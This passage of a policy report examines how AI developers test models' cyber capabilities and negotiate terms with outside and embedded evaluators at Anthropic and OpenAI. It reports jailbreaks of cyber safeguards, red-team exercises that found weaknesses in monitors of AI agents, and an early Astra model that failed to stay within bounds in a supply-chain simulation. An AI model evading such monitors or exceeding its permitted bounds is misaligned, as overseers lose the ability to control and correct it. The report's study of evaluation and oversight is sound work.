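The companies also define how much cyber capability is too much. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 guidance sets out six members' cyber thresholds, which differ more than its description of an emerging consensus suggests.

Meta, OpenAI, Amazon and Google DeepMind could agree about everything a model can do and still disagree about whether it needs stronger safeguards. A model that could break into a hospital's fully patched network by itself, but never found a new vulnerability, would reach Meta's first threshold, which covers the automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network. OpenAI would probably rate it High, because its definition of High includes automated attacks on reasonably hardened targets. The model would not reach Amazon's threshold, which requires it to help a moderately skilled person discover new, valuable vulnerabilities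 and automate their exploitation. Google DeepMind's decision would depend on whether the model's help added enough expected harm "at severe scale".

Most of the frameworks focus on attackers with little skill. The Forum observes that they generally don't cover how highly skilled, well-resourced groups might use a model, although these groups could do the most damage. GTG-1002, which ran its espionage campaign through Claude Code, was such a group. The Forum also doesn't settle how to weigh a model that helps thousands of novices a little against one that makes a single large attack possible.

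The Forum describes testing models before any safeguards are in place, after the developer has added them, and as close to release as possible. It recommends combining several kinds of evidence but acknowledges that nobody yet knows which combination is enough. Developers give their models different tools and prompts, so one company's score on a hacking test is hard to compare with another's. This problem would exist even if every developer were honest, and an outside body could solve it by testing every company's models in the same way.

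### What the building team does better

A developer can test a model long before anyone else sees it. OpenAI, for example, restricted internal work on Astra during development because of what its early tests showed. An evaluator who received only the finished model could not have influenced that decision.

Outsiders can get early access too, though it is of limited use if they have little time to test. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and the outside tests of GPT-5 covered offensive cyber skills. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the company said it had given outside testers both early versions of o3 and the final release candidates. But TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR, one of those testers, complained of having less time with o3 than with an earlier model.

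Insiders may also be better at drawing out a model's full skill. Astra did better against hardened targets in OpenAI's own experiments than in Irregular's tests. But the difference may come from the computing time and web access OpenAI gave it rather than from OpenAI's knowledge of the model. If so, a developer could give an outside tester the same resources.

The strongest advantage of testing in-house is that the building team can act on what it finds. In Amazon's contest, the Virginia Tech team turned its model's failures into training examples and won the next tournament. An outside tester can only recommend such changes. An outsider also could not have moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, as Anthropic did in 2026, though Anthropic still overlooked its own model tests in that effort.

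### What the building team misses

There is fairly direct evidence that fresh testers find new weaknesses. METR's *Updates* page records two three-week exercises in 2026 on the systems that watch for misbehaviour by AI agents inside Anthropic and OpenAI. A METR employee attacked some of Anthropic's systems, and a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research tested OpenAI's. Both exercises found vulnerabilities that METR describes as novel. Similarly, the UK AI Security Institute needed only about 10 hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's cyber safeguards.

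Outside tests can also contradict a reassuring result. Astra stayed within bounds in OpenAI's tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, but an early version did not in the UK institute's supply-chain simulation. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, VentureBeat quoted Anthropic as saying that no single research team can explore every productive idea for a test.

Teams also get good at their own tests. The winning model in Amazon's contest did much better against old attacks than against new ones, and OpenAI's malware set became so easy that it no longer distinguished one Codex model from the next. This can happen without dishonesty, because people fix the failures they know about and then measure again with the examples that revealed them.

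It is harder to show that launch deadlines or money distort the results. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without first fixing six universal jailbreaks, but it gave its reasons. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued the company, alleging an "internal culture" that puts growth and speed ahead of safety, but no court finding supports the allegation yet. There is also contrary evidence, since Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale and OpenAI interrupted work on Astra, and both decisions must have been expensive. The commercial interest may show more clearly in what companies publish. OpenAI's Codex cards, for example, reported how often the models refused malware requests but not how often they refused legitimate ones.

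A company's interpretation of its results can also be too generous. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that the section on AI research done by AI did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and overly coarse questions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August edition, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Neither review concerns hacking, but they show that an outsider with access to a company's private data can reach a different conclusion about whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's and Anthropic's cyber ratings depend on the same kind of judgement.

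### Contractors and government institutes

Until late 2026, contractors and two government bodies did most outside cyber testing. Irregular tested nearly finished models for OpenAI, which published the results in its system cards. Irregular also wrote its own account of Astra. A contractor depends on its client for access and business, so it has a reason to avoid a dispute with that client.

The UK institute and the US government's CAISI don't depend on developers for income. Both have tested closed models with some safeguards switched off and have published assessments under their own names. They still need a developer's cooperation to access a closed model before release. They can test an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 without anyone's permission, but only once it is available for everyone to download.

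Neither institute decides whether a company may release a model. The export controls on Fable 5 show that a government can stop a model. But they are a poor template for routine oversight, because they came after the launch and led Anthropic to cut off every customer.

METR has worked with more AI companies than most outside groups have. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. According to its *Featured Research* page, METR accepts no payment for such assessments, although companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it free use of their models.

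### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

In September 2026, after the summer's incidents, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise on 12 September.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started to receive employee-level access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly object to these redactions without revealing the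 redacted content.

Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is developing three levels, and evaluators at the lowest level carry out a narrow investigation and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is at that level and is reviewing the section on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting company, as its first embedded evaluator and will fund the work directly. The two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, and Accenture does not meet that condition. Faculty, the Accenture business leading the work, may still do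 useful tests, but a favourable report from Accenture would deserve less weight than one from METR.

The right to redact can limit how much of the evidence readers see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that this assessment was separate from the embedded programme. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but argues that the redacted details could show competitors how to go faster.

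The same reasoning would apply to cyber tests, perhaps more strongly. A report that explained exactly how a tester got Fable to write an exploit would help attackers until Anthropic fixed the weakness. If those details are redacted, readers have to trust the evaluator's judgement instead of checking it, so the evaluator's independence matters more.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI began to set its conditions in September. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company published seven principles for outside assessors, one of which gives it time to fix problems before publication. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four organisations. Their published terms vary considerably:

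| Assessor | What it examines | What it can see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Selected models, training data, flagged behaviour and approved staff | Two reports, after redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after redactions |
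| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models and selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | A report on released models only, after redactions |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Findings as the work progresses, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

This is more access than most outside testers had before, but it isn't what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to staff. If an employee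 not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

Restrictions like these could have hidden much of what went wrong in the summer. An assessor who saw only test results and model transcripts might never have learned how OpenAI's staff handled the warnings before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

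The assessors have some protection. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI and is allowed to explain publicly what limited its work. OpenAI cannot redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Transluce takes no payment, will report which access requests OpenAI refused, and will give its complete findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee.

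Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate and, in many cases, approves each member of their teams. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) Screening people who will handle secret models is reasonable, but OpenAI could also use that power to keep out a known critic. Three safety employees whom OpenAI had recently fired also criticised the terms. They had worked closely with METR on the Hugging Face investigation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

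Zvi Mowshowitz is less critical in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He considers all four organisations good choices and welcomes the work, but notes that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The first assessments leave another gap for coding models, because they focus on how models behave during training and inside the company. None is mainly meant to test whether a customer can get Codex to write ransomware, or whether the classifiers block too many honest programmers. For those questions, the public still depends on OpenAI's own figures, its contractors and the two government institutes.

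By the end of November, METR's team was working inside Anthropic. OpenAI had signed its agreements, but its assessors had not yet reported. Transluce's six weeks were due to start in early December.

### Voluntary promises and legal duties

At the end of September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord has had some effect, since OpenAI cited it when announcing the four assessors, but it leaves each company to negotiate what its evaluators may see and publish. The evaluators negotiate from a weak position because they need access more than a company needs any particular evaluator.

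In Illinois, SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. A legal duty would at least prevent a developer from dropping its auditor after a bad year. But OpenAI published cards for four Codex models between May and December 2025, and at that pace most models would be released between audits. An annual audit is better suited to checking whether a company follows its procedures than to approving a particular model. That check would still be valuable, because none of OpenAI's four assessors is responsible for it.

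### Should an evaluator be able to stop a release?

A compromise would be to separate the evaluators from the building team, give them the model early and let them influence its release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can already recommend against a release, and METR already has early access to models at Anthropic. However, none of the published terms for embedded evaluators lets an outsider block or delay a model, so there is no record of how well such a power would work.

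The argument for giving evaluators a say is that their findings otherwise come too late. METR published its doubts about Anthropic's early-warning threshold in November, but they concerned models from July. If it had raised similar doubts about a cyber threshold, customers would already have been using the model for months by the time it published them.

But a full veto would give companies, which choose their own evaluators, an even stronger reason to choose lenient ones. The tests are also not good enough to make one evaluator's verdict final. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to draw many conclusions from test results about settings other than the ones tested. An evaluator who could block a model on such evidence would sometimes keep a useful tool from defenders for no good reason, without anyone finding out.

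A more modest rule would require that the board receive the evaluator's written opinion before the release, along with a list of what the evaluator was not allowed to see. If the board went ahead against that advice, the company would have to publish the disagreement. Transluce's arrangement is already close to this in one respect, because its unredacted findings go to a committee that can halt a release, but OpenAI does not have to wait for them. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow the pilot with a longer assessment in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect release decisions.
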